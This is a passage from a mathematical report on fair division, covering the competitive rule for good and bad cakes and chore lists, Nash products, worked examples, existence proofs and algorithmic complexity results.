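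His proof gives each person a positive weight wᵢ, with weights summing to 1, and gives every crumb to the person for whom fᵢ/wᵢ is largest. Any such division is efficient, because it maximises the sum of everyone's vᵢ(Xᵢ)/wᵢ, and a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would increase that sum. But it can be very unfair, since a person with a tiny weight gets almost everything. The division is competitive if the weights are proportional to the values uᵢ that people end up with, because each crumb then goes to the person with the largest fᵢ/uᵢ.

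To find such weights, Weller takes the values that result from each choice of weights and rescales them to add up to 1. When people tie for some part of the cake, many divisions are possible, and the values they produce form a convex set by Lyapunov's theorem. By Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, if a rule assigns a convex set to each point and the sets change without sudden jumps, some point belongs to the set assigned to it. Here that point is a list of weights proportional to the resulting values. The proof has to treat weights of zero separately because it involves dividing by the weights.

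With two people, we can find the right weights by hand. Suppose Nina and Omar inherit an orchard and a meadow. Nina wants only the orchard, so she values it at 1. Omar values the orchard at 2/3 and the meadow at 1/3. Let t be Nina's weight divided by Omar's.

- If t is less than 3/2, Nina gets the whole orchard and Omar gets the meadow. Her value is three times his, so t should have been 3.
- If t is more than 3/2, Omar gets everything and Nina gets nothing, so t should have been 0.
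- If t is exactly 3/2, they tie for the orchard and can split it in any proportion. If Nina gets three quarters of it, her value is 3/4 and Omar's is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The ratio is 3/2, as required.

The orchard then costs 4/3 and the meadow 2/3. Nina's three quarters of the orchard cost 1, and so does everything Omar has.

### The largest product

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that the competitive divisions of a good cake are exactly the divisions with the largest Nash product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, where each u is the value a person places on their own share. The product is named after John Nash, who used it in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Eisenberg showed in 1961 that the same is true for finite lists of goods.

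One direction follows from the efficiency proof. In any other division Y, the n ratios vᵢ(Yᵢ)/uᵢ add up to at most n, so their average is at most 1. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, their product is also at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every ratio is 1. So no division has a larger Nash product than the competitive one, and any division with the same product gives each person the same value as the competitive one does.

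For the other direction, suppose a division has the largest product. If Bob gives Ann a sliver of length ε from his share, the logarithm of the product changes by about ε × (f_Ann/u_Ann − f_Bob/u_Bob), with f_Ann and f_Bob measured at the sliver. This change can't be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. Each point of the cake therefore belongs to the person with the largest fᵢ/uᵢ there. If we use this largest ratio as the price density, Bob's share costs u_Bob/u_Bob = 1. Everyone else's share also costs 1, so all three conditions are met.

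This also proves Weller's theorem without a fixed point. Lyapunov's theorem ensures that some division has the largest product, and that division is competitive.

The values are therefore unique, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that the prices are too. There can still be more than one competitive division. For example, Carol's chocolate can be any sixth of the cake that is chocolate, as long as Ann gets the rest of the chocolate. But each person's value is the same in every competitive division, so nobody has a reason to argue about which one to choose.

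On the two-flavoured cake, the competitive division for Ann and Bob has a Nash product of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Cut and choose with Ann as the cutter gives 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12. Both divisions are envy-free and efficient, so they differ only in who gains from the disagreement about flavours. Each person's choice of units doesn't affect which division has the largest product, because doubling all of Ann's numbers, for example, doubles the product of every division.

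Other rules also choose an efficient division. A group could maximise the sum of values, or make the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For Nina and Omar, these two rules and the competitive rule all give different results.

| Rule | Nina | Omar | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Competitive rule (largest product) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 | 3/8 |
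| Highest lowest value | 3/5 | 3/5 | 6/5 | 9/25 |

Maximising the sum leaves Omar with less than his fair share. Raising the lowest value always gives everyone a fair share, but with more people it can leave somebody envious. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai give an example with five people and three slices. Three people want only the third slice. Bob values the second slice at 1/3 and the third at 2/3, and Alice values the first at 2/5 and the second at 3/5. Raising the lowest value gives Alice the first slice and Bob the whole of the second, because Bob would otherwise fall below 1/3. Alice values her own share at 2/5 and Bob's at 3/5, so she envies him. Under the competitive rule she would also get a sixth of the second slice, and would then value both shares at 1/2.

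### More cake, or more people

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that under the competitive rule, nobody ends up with less value when the cake grows, and none of the existing people ends up with more when another person claims a share. If a rule makes some people lose when the cake grows, it can give them a reason to destroy part of the cake, as farmers sometimes burn part of a harvest to raise its price.

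Their proof shows that no part of the old cake gets more expensive when new cake arrives. Suppose some of it did, and let D be all of the old cake that did. Anyone who buys some of D at the new prices gets her best value for money there. At the old prices, D was cheaper and the rest of the old cake cost at least as much as it does now, so D was a strictly better buy for her than anything outside it. She must have spent her whole budget on D. If there are k such people, D cost at least k at the old prices. At the new prices, these k people own all of D, so it costs at most k. This contradicts the assumption that D became more expensive.

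Since the old cake is no more expensive, everyone can still afford her old share, and what she buys now is at least as good. To see what happens when the number of people changes, suppose Carol leaves with her share. The prices and the other shares still meet the three conditions. If she then returns her share, the others have more cake to divide, so none of them loses. On the two-flavoured cake, Ann and Bob each go from 1/2 to 3/4 when Carol leaves.

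The older procedures don't have either property. Suppose Carol, who cares only about length, cuts a four-kilometre river bank in two, and an angler who wants only the third kilometre chooses a piece. She cuts at two kilometres, so he gets everything he wants. If the bank is five kilometres long, she cuts at two and a half, and he gets only half of the third kilometre. Under the competitive rule he gets all of it in both cases, and Carol's share grows from three kilometres to four. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai note that the last diminisher, the moving knife, the halving method and the Selfridge-Conway procedure can also make people worse off when there is more cake or fewer people.

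These results are about the value of each share, not its fraction of the total. If somebody likes the new land but others like it more, her share can become a smaller fraction of the whole bank's value to her, even though it is worth no less to her than before.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai consider all rules that maximise a sum w(u₁) + … + w(uₙ) for some smooth, increasing function w. When w is the logarithm, this is the same as maximising the Nash product, as the competitive rule does. They prove that among these rules, only maximising the Nash product gives everyone a unique value, guarantees fair shares and never makes anyone worse off when the cake grows. This is a good reason to prefer the competitive rule to maximising the sum of values, though the result doesn't cover rules outside the family. It also depends on additive values. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg showed in 1974 that when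 people want goods in combination, a person can gain under competitive prices by throwing away some of what she owns.

### Finding the division

If everyone's density is constant on each of K stretches of the cake, the division becomes a problem about K goods. Let vᵢₖ be person i's value for the whole of stretch k, and xᵢₖ the fraction of it that she gets. The competitive division solves

maximise Σᵢ log(Σₖ vᵢₖ xᵢₖ), where Σᵢ xᵢₖ ≤ 1 for every stretch k and no xᵢₖ is negative.

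This is a convex program, so every local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard software solves it quickly. The solution also gives the prices, since the price of a stretch is the rate at which the maximum would rise if that stretch were slightly longer. This polynomial-time method appears as the Market Equilibrium Algorithm in Haris Aziz and Chun Ye's *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013).

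With general densities, the program has an unknown fraction for every person at every point of the cake, which is infinitely many. Gao and Kroer (2020), in *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division*, prove that it still has a solution, that nobody has to share a point, and that the solution is the competitive division. They had to prove this from first principles, because the usual theory of convex programs needs a condition that fails here. They also show that one can find the prices by choosing only n numbers. Write βᵢ for the price that person i pays per unit of value, which is 1/uᵢ. The right numbers are the ones that minimise

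∫ maxᵢ βᵢ fᵢ(x) dx − Σᵢ log βᵢ.

The integral is the price of the whole cake. Ann and Bob's preferences are symmetric, so we can use the same β for both, and the expression becomes 3β/2 − 2 log β. It is smallest at β = 4/3, which gives each of them a value of 3/4.

Budgets can differ if people have unequal claims. Each person's share of the cake, by her own valuation, is then at least her share of the total budget. If Ann has a claim to 2/5 of the two-flavoured cake and Bob to 3/5, the division by flavour is still competitive, but the chocolate has a lower price and the vanilla a higher one than with equal budgets. Bob gets some of the chocolate only if his claim is more than three quarters.

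Gao and Kroer's main practical result is for piecewise-linear densities, whose graphs consist of straight lines. With these densities, nobody knows in advance where the cuts should go. Suppose Mona's density falls steadily from 2 at the left end to 0 at the right end, and she shares the cake with Carol. The competitive cut is at 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423. Mona gets the left piece, worth 2/3 to her, and Carol gets the right piece, worth 1/√3, or about 0.577, to her. Since the cut is at an irrational point, a computer working with fractions can only approximate it.

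On a stretch where all densities are straight lines, the price is the highest of n straight lines. Each line is the highest on at most one interval, so nobody needs more than one interval there. The order of the people from left to right is also known beforehand, so only the positions of the cuts remain to be found. People are ordered by their density at the left end of the stretch divided by their value for the whole stretch, with the largest ratio first. Gao and Kroer describe the values that people can reach on such a stretch with a small number of linear and quadratic constraints. This turns the whole problem into a conic program, a type of convex program that commercial software can solve quickly.

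It is hard to prove anything about that software's running time, because the theory of its method doesn't yet cover the kind of constraint that the logarithms produce. So Gao and Kroer also give a slower method that is guaranteed to give each person a share within ε of her competitive value, made up of at most K intervals. Its running time grows like n⁴K times a logarithmic factor. For other densities, or for very large groups, they repeatedly pick a random point of the cake, see whose βᵢ fᵢ is highest there, and adjust the βᵢ a little. With high probability, this comes close to the right prices.

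### What the rule demands

All of these methods need people's densities, not just answers to a few queries. The densities are easy to get if the cake has a handful of uniform parts, such as an orchard and a meadow, and much harder to get if tastes change continuously along a coast.

The methods also assume that people tell the truth, and a well-informed person can gain by lying. Suppose Ann knows that Bob values the vanilla at 3/4 and claims to value it at slightly less than that. Both now report a low value for the chocolate, so its price is only about 1/2. Ann buys all of it and spends the rest of her budget on nearly a third of the vanilla. Her share is worth almost 5/6 to her, about what she could get in cut and choose as a cutter who knew Bob's tastes. Bob still gets half, because the proof that he gets a fair share uses only his own report. If Bob lies in the same way, each of them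 gets the flavour they like less, worth 1/4 to them.

*Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* shows that, under the competitive rule, not even a group of people can gain by lying together if each person values certain parts of the cake equally per unit of length and cares nothing for the rest. For broader classes of tastes, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai cite a 2015 result by Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen that, under mild technical conditions, any rule that makes honesty everyone's best choice without using chance leaves somebody with no cake. So the possibility of lying is not a reason to prefer some other fair rule that doesn't use chance.

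Finally, the rule requires cuts, but if densities are constant on K stretches, at most K + n − 1 pieces are enough. Whenever several people share several stretches in a cycle, they can pass pieces of equal price around it until one of them has nothing left in one of the stretches, without changing anyone's value. An estate with five fields therefore needs few pieces, but one person may still get land in several places. If a cake has chocolate at both ends and vanilla in the middle, for example, Ann has to get both ends. The competitive rule gives her and Bob 3/4 each, and a single interval worth 3/4 to her would contain all the vanilla, which he needs for his share.

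Some cakes need fewer cuts. Barman and Rathi (2020), in *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, consider people who can be ordered so that, from left to right along the cake, each person's density never falls relative to that of the person before her. Linear densities fit this description, and so do bell curves of equal width centred on different points. Ann, Carol and Bob, in that order, fit it on the two-flavoured cake. For such people, every envy-free division into connected pieces is also efficient, but it need not be competitive. If Ann and Bob get end pieces of length 2/7 and Carol gets the middle, the division is efficient and each person's piece is worth 3/7 to them, whereas the competitive rule gives Ann and Bob a value of 1/2 each and Carol 1/3.

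## The competitive rule for a list of bads

Each person's value is the same in every competitive division of a good cake, but with bads it can differ from one competitive division to another, even for a finite list of divisible tasks such as cleaning the rooms of a building. Such a list is equivalent to a bad cake made up of one stretch per task, with everyone's cost density constant on each stretch.

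### Pay instead of prices

Suppose every task pays a certain amount of play money, and everyone has to earn the same sum, say 1. A person may do any part of any task and earns that part of its pay. A division follows the competitive rule if, at some rates of pay, everyone earns her sum at the lowest possible cost to herself and the shares fit together into the whole list. If all costs are positive, this amounts to three conditions:

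1. Every task has positive pay.
2. Everyone's share pays exactly 1.
3. Each person's share contains only work that costs her the least per unit of pay.

As with goods, the conditions determine the pay once we know what everyone bears. Let fᵢ be person i's cost density and uᵢ the total cost of her share. She earns 1 at a cost of uᵢ, so all the work she does costs her uᵢ per unit of pay, and all other work costs her at least that much. The pay density is therefore

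p(x) = min over all i of fᵢ(x)/uᵢ.

For a good cake the formula has a maximum in place of the minimum. For any piece Z with total pay P(Z), it implies that

cᵢ(Z) ≥ uᵢ × P(Z),

where cᵢ is person i's cost measure. The proofs that a competitive division is envy-free and efficient then carry over from the good cake with the inequalities reversed. In particular, for any other division Y, the ratios cᵢ(Yᵢ)/uᵢ add up to at least n.

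### Three competitive divisions of one floor

Ann and Bob have to scrub the two-flavoured floor. Ann's cost density is 3/2 on the chocolate half and 1/2 on the vanilla half, and Bob's is the reverse. There are three competitive divisions, each with a different pair of costs for Ann and Bob.

| Pay density, chocolate | Pay density, vanilla | Ann scrubs | Bob scrubs | Ann's cost | Bob's cost | Product of costs |
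|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | all the vanilla | all the chocolate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1 | all the vanilla, a third of the chocolate | two thirds of the chocolate | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | two thirds of the vanilla | all the chocolate, a third of the vanilla | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

In the second line, the vanilla half pays 1/2 and the chocolate half pays 3/2. Chocolate is three times as tiresome as vanilla to Ann and pays three times as much, so she is willing to do either. She earns 1/2 from the vanilla and 1/2 from a third of the chocolate. Bob earns 1 from the other two thirds of the chocolate, which he minds less and which pays better. Neither envies the other, and no change could help one of them without hurting the other. But Ann still bears half of the job by her own measure, so Bob gets the whole benefit of their different tastes.

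Several divisions are possible because a fall in pay can make people work more. If, starting from the first line, the pay for vanilla falls slightly and the pay for chocolate rises by the same amount, Ann still prefers vanilla. But she now has to scrub more than all of it to earn her sum, while Bob earns his by scrubbing less than all of the chocolate. Too much labour is offered for vanilla, which suggests lowering its pay again. The imbalance ends only when chocolate pays three times as much as vanilla and Ann is ready to switch. With a good cake, the corresponding effect is stabilising, because people buy more of a cheaper flavour and push its price back up.

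### The theorem of 2017

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that competitive divisions of bads always exist, and that they are exactly the efficient divisions in which everyone bears a positive cost and the costs form a critical point of the Nash product. A cost profile is critical if all feasible cost profiles lie on one side of the plane tangent, at that profile, to the surface of constant product. Critical points can be local maxima or local minima of the product along the efficient frontier or, with three or more people, saddle points.

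For Ann and Bob, the efficient frontier consists of two line segments, from (0, 1) to (1/4, 1/4) and from there to (1, 0), with Ann's cost listed first. Along the frontier, the product of their costs rises from 0 to 1/12 at (1/6, 1/2), falls to 1/16 at (1/4, 1/4), rises to 1/12 again at (1/2, 1/6) and falls back to 0. The three competitive profiles are the two local maxima and the local minimum between them.

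The argument that the values are unique for a good cake does not work for bads. It used the fact that the ratios of new to competitive values add up to at most n, which limits their product. For bads the ratios add up to at least n, which does not limit their product in either direction, since one ratio can be close to 0 while another is large.

Neither minimizing nor maximizing the product of disutilities over all feasible divisions gives a useful rule. The smallest product is 0, which occurs whenever someone gets none of the bads. The division with the largest product is usually wasteful. For the floor, the largest product is 9/16, when Ann scrubs the chocolate and Bob the vanilla, each with a disutility of 3/4.

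The proof that a competitive division exists uses two convex sets of cost profiles. The first contains every profile, feasible or not, whose product is at least some number λ. The second contains every profile that is at least as bad for everyone as some feasible profile. If λ is very large, the first set lies inside the second. At the smallest λ for which this holds, the surface of profiles with product λ touches the efficient frontier. A plane that supports the second set at the point of contact also supports the first, so it must be tangent to the surface, and the point is critical. This point also has the largest product of all efficient profiles. For the floor, contact happens at λ = 1/12, at both peaks at once.

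The theorem also covers unequal duties. If one person must earn twice as much as another, her burden enters the product squared. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example with two people and two tasks. The tasks are burdens of 1 and 8 for the first person, and of 1 and 2 for the second. The first person must earn 1 and the second must earn 2. If the tasks pay 1 and 2, each person does one task, and their burdens are 1 and 2. If the tasks pay 1/3 and 8/3, the first person does the first task and a quarter of the second, and the burdens are 3 and 3/2.

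Under the competitive rule, a list that mixes goods and bads leaves everyone with a gain, everyone with 0, or everyone with a loss. Suppose two people must divide tasks a and b and a reward c. Task a costs them 1 and 2, task b costs them 3 and 1, and c is worth λ to each. If each does the task that costs them less and they split the reward equally, each ends up with λ/2 − 1. When λ is more than 2, everyone can gain, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the rule then behaves as it does for goods, with a single profile that maximises the product of gains. When λ is exactly 2, everyone gets 0. When λ is less than 2, everyone loses, and there can be several profiles again.

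### How many profiles there can be

With two people, the tasks can be ordered by the ratio of Ann's disutility to Bob's. In an efficient division, Ann does the tasks at the low end and Bob does those at the high end. The boundary between their shares either falls between two tasks, in one of m − 1 places, or splits one of the m tasks. Each possibility gives at most one competitive profile, so there are at most 2m − 1. The floor example, which has two tasks, reaches the limit of three. With n people and two tasks, there are at most 2n − 1 competitive profiles. In both cases the number is odd except in rare borderline problems.

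With more people and tasks, the number of competitive profiles can grow exponentially. Suppose six flatmates have five tasks. Five of the flatmates each specialise in a different task, which costs them 1, while every other task costs them 3. The sixth has a cost of 1 for every task. Choose any t of the five specialists, where t is at least 1. Let their specialities pay (t + 1)/t each and the other tasks pay 1 each. Each chosen specialist does t/(t + 1) of her speciality, and the other specialists do all of theirs. The sixth flatmate does the remaining 1/(t + 1) of each chosen specialist's task. Everyone earns 1, and nobody can earn it at a lower cost. There are 31 ways to choose the specialists, so there are at least 31 competitive profiles. The sixth flatmate's cost is 1/2 if she helps one specialist and 5/6 if she helps all five.

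Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the number can be as high as 2^min(n, m) − 1 when n and m differ. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy prove that it never exceeds the smaller of (2m + 1)^(n(n − 1)/2) and (2n + 1)^(m(m − 1)/2). For two people this gives 2m + 1, which is close to the true maximum, but for larger groups the two bounds are far apart.

### Choosing one profile

A group has to choose one division, and people disagree about which. Bogomolnaia and colleagues propose the efficient division with the largest product of costs, though they offer no fairness argument for it. They prove that this division is competitive and that, except in rare cases, its cost profile is unique. If c in the mixed example is changed to a third task that costs each person 1, there are four competitive profiles: (1, 2), (3/2, 3/2), (2, 1) and (5/2, 5/6). Their rule selects (3/2, 3/2), which looks sensible.

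The proposal works badly for the floor. The equal profile has the smallest product of the three, so it is rejected, and the two lopsided profiles tie. The tie also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in the reported costs. Suppose Ann reports a cost of 1/4 for the vanilla half and 0.74 for the chocolate half. (Her total is then not exactly 1, but the rule doesn't depend on the units people use.) The largest product belongs to the division in which she scrubs two thirds of the vanilla, at a cost of 1/6. If she reports 0.76 for the chocolate half instead, the largest product belongs to the division in which she also scrubs part of the chocolate, and her cost roughly triples to just over 1/2.

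When there are two people, another option is to choose the median competitive profile, an idea Brânzei and Sandomirskiy attribute to the same authors. The efficient profiles lie in a row from the best for Ann to the best for Bob, and the number of competitive ones is almost always odd. For the floor, the median is the equal profile. But every rule that chooses a single competitive profile has jumps.

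Two people can avoid the problem by dividing exemptions instead of work. The competitive rule for goods then gives a single profile that changes continuously with their reports. In the floor example, Ann is exempted from the chocolate and Bob from the vanilla, so each bears 1/4. With three or more people, this method can fail because no one can be exempted from the same work more than once.

For larger groups, the difficulty extends beyond the competitive rule. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with four or more people and two or more bads, no rule that selects a single cost profile can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. A rule is continuous if small changes in people's costs cause only small changes in the result.

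A household of four with two tasks illustrates why. Ella finds washing all the dishes 1/5 as bad as cleaning all the windows, and Finn finds it 1/4 as bad. For Greta it is 4 times as bad and for Hugo 5 times. The efficient envy-free divisions form three separate clusters:

- Ella washes all the dishes and cleans between 1/16 and 1/10 of the windows, and the others clean equal parts of the rest.
- The second cluster contains the division in which Ella and Finn halve the dishes while Greta and Hugo halve the windows.
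- Hugo cleans all the windows and washes between 1/16 and 1/10 of the dishes, and the others wash equal parts of the rest.

To get from the first cluster to the second, the household would have to pass through the division in which Ella washes all the dishes and the others each clean a third of the windows. In that division Finn envies Ella, because he finds washing all the dishes only a quarter as bad as cleaning all the windows.

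Suppose a rule picks a division outside the first cluster. Now let Greta's and Hugo's tastes change gradually until they too find the dishes less than a third as bad as the windows, but still relatively worse than Finn does. The first cluster stays where it was, and at the end it contains the only efficient envy-free divisions, so the rule must have jumped at some point. If the rule instead picks a division in the first cluster, the same argument works with the third cluster and a gradual change in Ella's and Finn's tastes.

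### When less work makes someone worse off

Under the competitive rule for a good cake, nobody is worse off when there is more cake. The equivalent for bads would be that nobody is worse off when there is less work. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show with a small example that no rule can guarantee this if it always selects one efficient cost profile and gives everyone a fair share.

Two people must divide two tasks, which the first person counts as 1 and 4 and the second counts as 4 and 1. If each does the task she minds less, both bear 1. In any efficient division, at least one of them bears 1 or less, because otherwise both would prefer this one. Suppose the first person does, and the first task is then cut to 1/9 of its size. The second person counts the remaining work as 4/9 + 1 = 13/9, so a fair division gives her at most half of that, 13/18. She can therefore do at most 13/18 of the second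 task. The first person has to do at least the other 5/18, which she counts as 4 × 5/18 = 10/9. She is worse off than before, although most of the first task is gone. If it was the second person who bore 1 or less, cutting the second task to 1/9 makes her worse off in the same way.

Under the median competitive profile, a person can end up much worse off when a task becomes easier. As the first task shrinks from its full size to a quarter, each person keeps doing one task, and the first person's disutility falls from 1 to 1/4. Below a quarter, the only competitive profile has her doing half of all the work by her own measure, so her disutility jumps to just over 2. When the first task is at 1/9 of its size, her disutility is 37/18, or about 2.06. A worker in her position has a reason to hide that a task has become easier, or even to create more work.

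### The egalitarian rule

The main rival of the competitive rule is the egalitarian rule, which does not use pay. It selects the efficient division in which everyone bears the same fraction of the disutility she would have from doing the whole list. If all disutilities are positive, a group can find this division by minimizing the largest fraction anyone bears, a linear program that standard software solves quickly even for large groups. The rule gives a single disutility profile, which varies continuously with people's disutilities for the tasks. Everyone always gets a fair share, since the group could split every task equally and the rule does at least as well. A new helper never increases anyone's disutility, because the group could let her do nothing and keep the old division.

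In the floor example, the egalitarian rule gives Ann and Bob 1/4 each. It also has the defect described in the last section, as any single-valued, efficient rule that guarantees fair shares must. In the shrinking-task example, the first person's cost rises from 1 to about 1.71.

It can also leave people envious. In the household of four, the dishes are 1/6 of the whole list for Ella and 1/5 for Finn, so she washes 6/11 of them and he washes 5/11. Each then bears 1/11 of the list by their own valuation. Greta and Hugo divide the windows in the same way. Ella would rather have Finn's share. She washes more dishes than he does because she dislikes the windows more, although neither of them cleans any windows. One possible division under the competitive rule gives Ella and Finn half the dishes each.

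Ella could also gain by lying under the egalitarian rule. If she claimed that the windows were only four times as bad as the dishes, instead of five times, the rule would ask her to wash just under half of the dishes. The competitive rule has a property that Bogomolnaia and colleagues call Independence of Lost Bids. If a person does none of some task in a competitive division and then reports an even higher cost for it, the division is still competitive. They also prove that, for bads, any rule that is efficient, treats people with identical costs equally and has this property must include every competitive division among its choices.

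This is a serious argument for the competitive rule, but it applies only to the whole set of competitive divisions. A rule that picks one competitive profile cannot have the property, since it leaves out some competitive divisions. Choosing the profile with the largest product is an example. When Ann reported 0.74 for the chocolate, she scrubbed none of it, yet raising her report to 0.76 changed the division completely. A group that wants a single answer therefore has to give up this property, though any competitive profile it picks is still envy-free.

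### Finding the divisions when the list is short

If we know who does which tasks in a competitive division, but not how much of each, we can work out the pay and the costs. Suppose Ann does some of both halves of the floor and Bob does only chocolate. Since both scrub chocolate, each unit of its length must account for the same fraction of Ann's total cost, u_Ann, as of Bob's, u_Bob. Chocolate costs Ann three times as much as it costs Bob, so u_Ann = 3u_Bob. The chocolate half pays (3/4)/u_Ann and the vanilla half pays (1/4)/u_Ann. Together they pay 2, the sum that Ann and Bob have to earn, so u_Ann = 1/2 and u_Bob = 1/6.

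Brânzei and Sandomirskiy turn this into a procedure that finds every competitive profile:

1. List the patterns of who does what that can occur in an efficient division.
2. For each pattern, work out the only cost profile that could be competitive.
3. Check whether the work can be shared out at the resulting pay so that everyone earns her sum. This is a standard problem about the largest flow through a network.

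The first step determines the running time. For a group of fixed size n, the number of operations grows like m to the power n(n − 1)/2 + 3, where m is the number of tasks, so it grows like m⁶ for three people and m⁹ for four. If the number of tasks is fixed and the group grows, the same formula holds with m and n exchanged. For three people and five tasks, Brânzei and Sandomirskiy consider it reasonable to try every pattern. A group that has the whole set of profiles can compare them and vote on them. If both the group and the list of tasks are large, listing all the profiles is infeasible because there may be exponentially many.

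Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, give an algorithm that easily finds one competitive division, however many people and tasks there are, when the table of costs has rank at most two. This holds, for example, if each task has a duration and a degree of dirtiness, and each person's cost is a weighted sum of the two, with her own weights. The people and the tasks can then be ordered so that people near the start suit tasks near the start. For each pair of neighbouring tasks, the algorithm sets the pay so that one person, initially the first in line, is indifferent between them. It scales the pay to the right total and finds who would be working at the boundary between the two tasks. If it is someone further down the line, she becomes the indifferent person, and the algorithm repeats. The indifferent person is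 only ever replaced by someone further down the line, so the algorithm stops, after a number of operations proportional to nm(n + m) for n people and m tasks.

Any list of two tasks has rank at most two. In the floor example, if Ann and the vanilla come first, the algorithm sets the pay for chocolate at three times the pay for vanilla and stops at once, with costs of 1/2 and 1/6. If Bob and the chocolate come first, it finds the other lopsided division. It can never find the equal division, because at equal pay neither Ann nor Bob is indifferent between the two tasks.

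### Adjusting the pay step by step

For larger problems, most methods search for the right rates of pay. For any rates of pay, one can find the least disutility at which each person could earn her sum, and multiply these amounts together. According to Kroer and colleagues, they and another researcher recast the problem in terms of this product in 2024, and the competitive rates of pay are its critical points when total pay is fixed.

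On the floor, let the chocolate half pay 1 + s and the vanilla half 1 − s. As long as s is between −1/2 and 1/2, Ann earns her sum most cheaply from vanilla and Bob from chocolate, so the product is

1/(4(1 − s)) × 1/(4(1 + s)) = 1/(16(1 − s²)).

This is 1/16 at s = 0 and rises to 1/12 at s = ±1/2. It falls beyond those two points because both people want to do the same flavour. The three critical points, s = 0 and s = ±1/2, are the three competitive divisions.

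Adjusting the pay by supply and demand amounts to moving uphill on this function. A task's pay falls if more labour is on offer than it needs, and rises if there is too little. From any starting point between −1/2 and 1/2 other than 0, small adjustments on the floor lead towards the nearest peak. So the slightest disturbance moves the process away from the equal division, and it ends near a lopsided one. Whether Ann or Bob benefits depends on the starting pay. For goods, the corresponding function is convex, so a similar process can lead to only one outcome.

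Approximate solutions are fairly easy to find. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods whose running time grows like a power of 1/ε, where ε is the error. One dates from 2022, and others apply standard optimisation techniques to the function of the pay. These methods are good enough for sharing housework, where nobody would notice an error of one part in a thousand. They are not an efficient way to get an exact answer, because each further digit of accuracy multiplies the running time by a constant factor. Kroer and colleagues mention a method that reaches an exact solution with a steady gain per step, but the gain depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily small.

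### The exact problem

In November 2026, Kroer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues independently proved that finding an exact competitive division of bads is CLS-complete. CLS is the class of search problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. PPAD also contains the search for connected envy-free divisions, and PLS contains problems where the task is to find a solution that no small change improves. A typical CLS problem is to find a level point on a smooth landscape. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any CLS-complete problem, and such an algorithm would contradict several standard assumptions in cryptography. For a list of goods, by contrast, exact polynomial-time algorithms have existed for more than two decades.

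Both proofs start from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, which is to find a point where no small change in a variable improves a quadratic function at more than a negligible rate. The function has many variables, each between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues build a list of bads in which task j pays an amount proportional to 1 + t·xⱼ, where xⱼ is one of the variables and t is tiny. Each person contributes the logarithm of some rate of pay to the logarithm of the product above. For tiny t, log(1 + t·xⱼ) is very close to t·xⱼ − t²xⱼ²/2, so the contributions contain squares of the variables. Extra people and tasks adjust the coefficients until the sum approximates the given quadratic function. A solution to the original problem can therefore be computed from competitive pay. Kroer and colleagues pair each person with a task of her own and encode the variables in how far each task's pay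 is from its owner's required earnings.

The constructions give people different sums to earn. In the version by Kroer and colleagues, some must earn 1 and others 2ᵏ, where k grows with the size of the problem. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, whose model allows unequal sums, had asked whether one competitive profile could be found in time polynomial in both the number of people and the number of tasks. For that model the answer is now no, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. The proofs don't directly settle the case where everyone must earn the same sum, which is the relevant one when people have equal duties.

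Kroer and colleagues also consider people who would rather do a mixture of tasks than a lot of one, using a standard family of cost functions. Exact pay can then be irrational, so they ask for an answer to a given number of digits, and this problem is also CLS-complete. They cite recent versions of step-by-step pay adjustment that are guaranteed to reach an approximate solution for the same family.

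## The competitive rule for a bad cake

A finite list of bads is a special case of a bad cake, but no finite list exactly describes a path that gets steadily steeper or a night shift that gets steadily harder. In 2017 Bogomolnaia and colleagues reviewed the literature on bad cakes and found proofs that envy-free divisions exist and studies of how the classic procedures adapt. They noted, however, that the cake literature "does not discuss the competitive rule for a bad cake".

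A search of later work turned up no published proof that a bad cake always has a competitive division. The closest result is a poster by Gavrilovich, Moulin and colleagues, *Competitive fair division of bads, hairy ball theorem and concentration effects*, which gives the competitive costs for one cake. The existence proof and the corridor example below were therefore worked out for this report. The proof follows the 2017 argument for lists.

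### A competitive division exists

As before, person i has the cost measure cᵢ and the cost density fᵢ, and uᵢ is the cost of her share to her. Whoever takes a part of the cake earns play money for it, and everyone has to earn a total of 1.

If each part of the cake has someone who doesn't mind it, the cake can be divided so that everyone gets only parts they don't mind. This division is envy-free and efficient, and no pay is needed. The proof deals with all other cases.

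1. List what each person bears in a division as a profile (u₁, …, uₙ). By Lyapunov's theorem, the achievable profiles form a convex and compact set. Barbanel, in *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, credits the version for whole divisions to Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz. Let K contain every achievable profile and every profile that is at least as bad for everyone as an achievable one. K is convex and closed. It contains every profile of non-negative costs that add up to 1 or more, because people can divide the work in any proportions that they all agree on.
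2. The profile in which everyone bears 0 is not in K. Since K is closed, the profiles close to it are not in K either, and some of these have only positive costs. Now take all profiles of non-negative costs that add up to at most 1 and do not lie in the interior of K. This set is compact, so the product of the costs has a largest value λ on it, at some profile u. As λ is positive, so is every uᵢ.
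3. Every profile with a product larger than λ lies in K. If its costs add up to more than 1, this follows from step 1, and if not, it follows from the choice of λ. Since K is closed, the profiles with a product of exactly λ lie in K too. The profiles with a product of at least λ form a convex region inside K, and this region touches the boundary of K at u.
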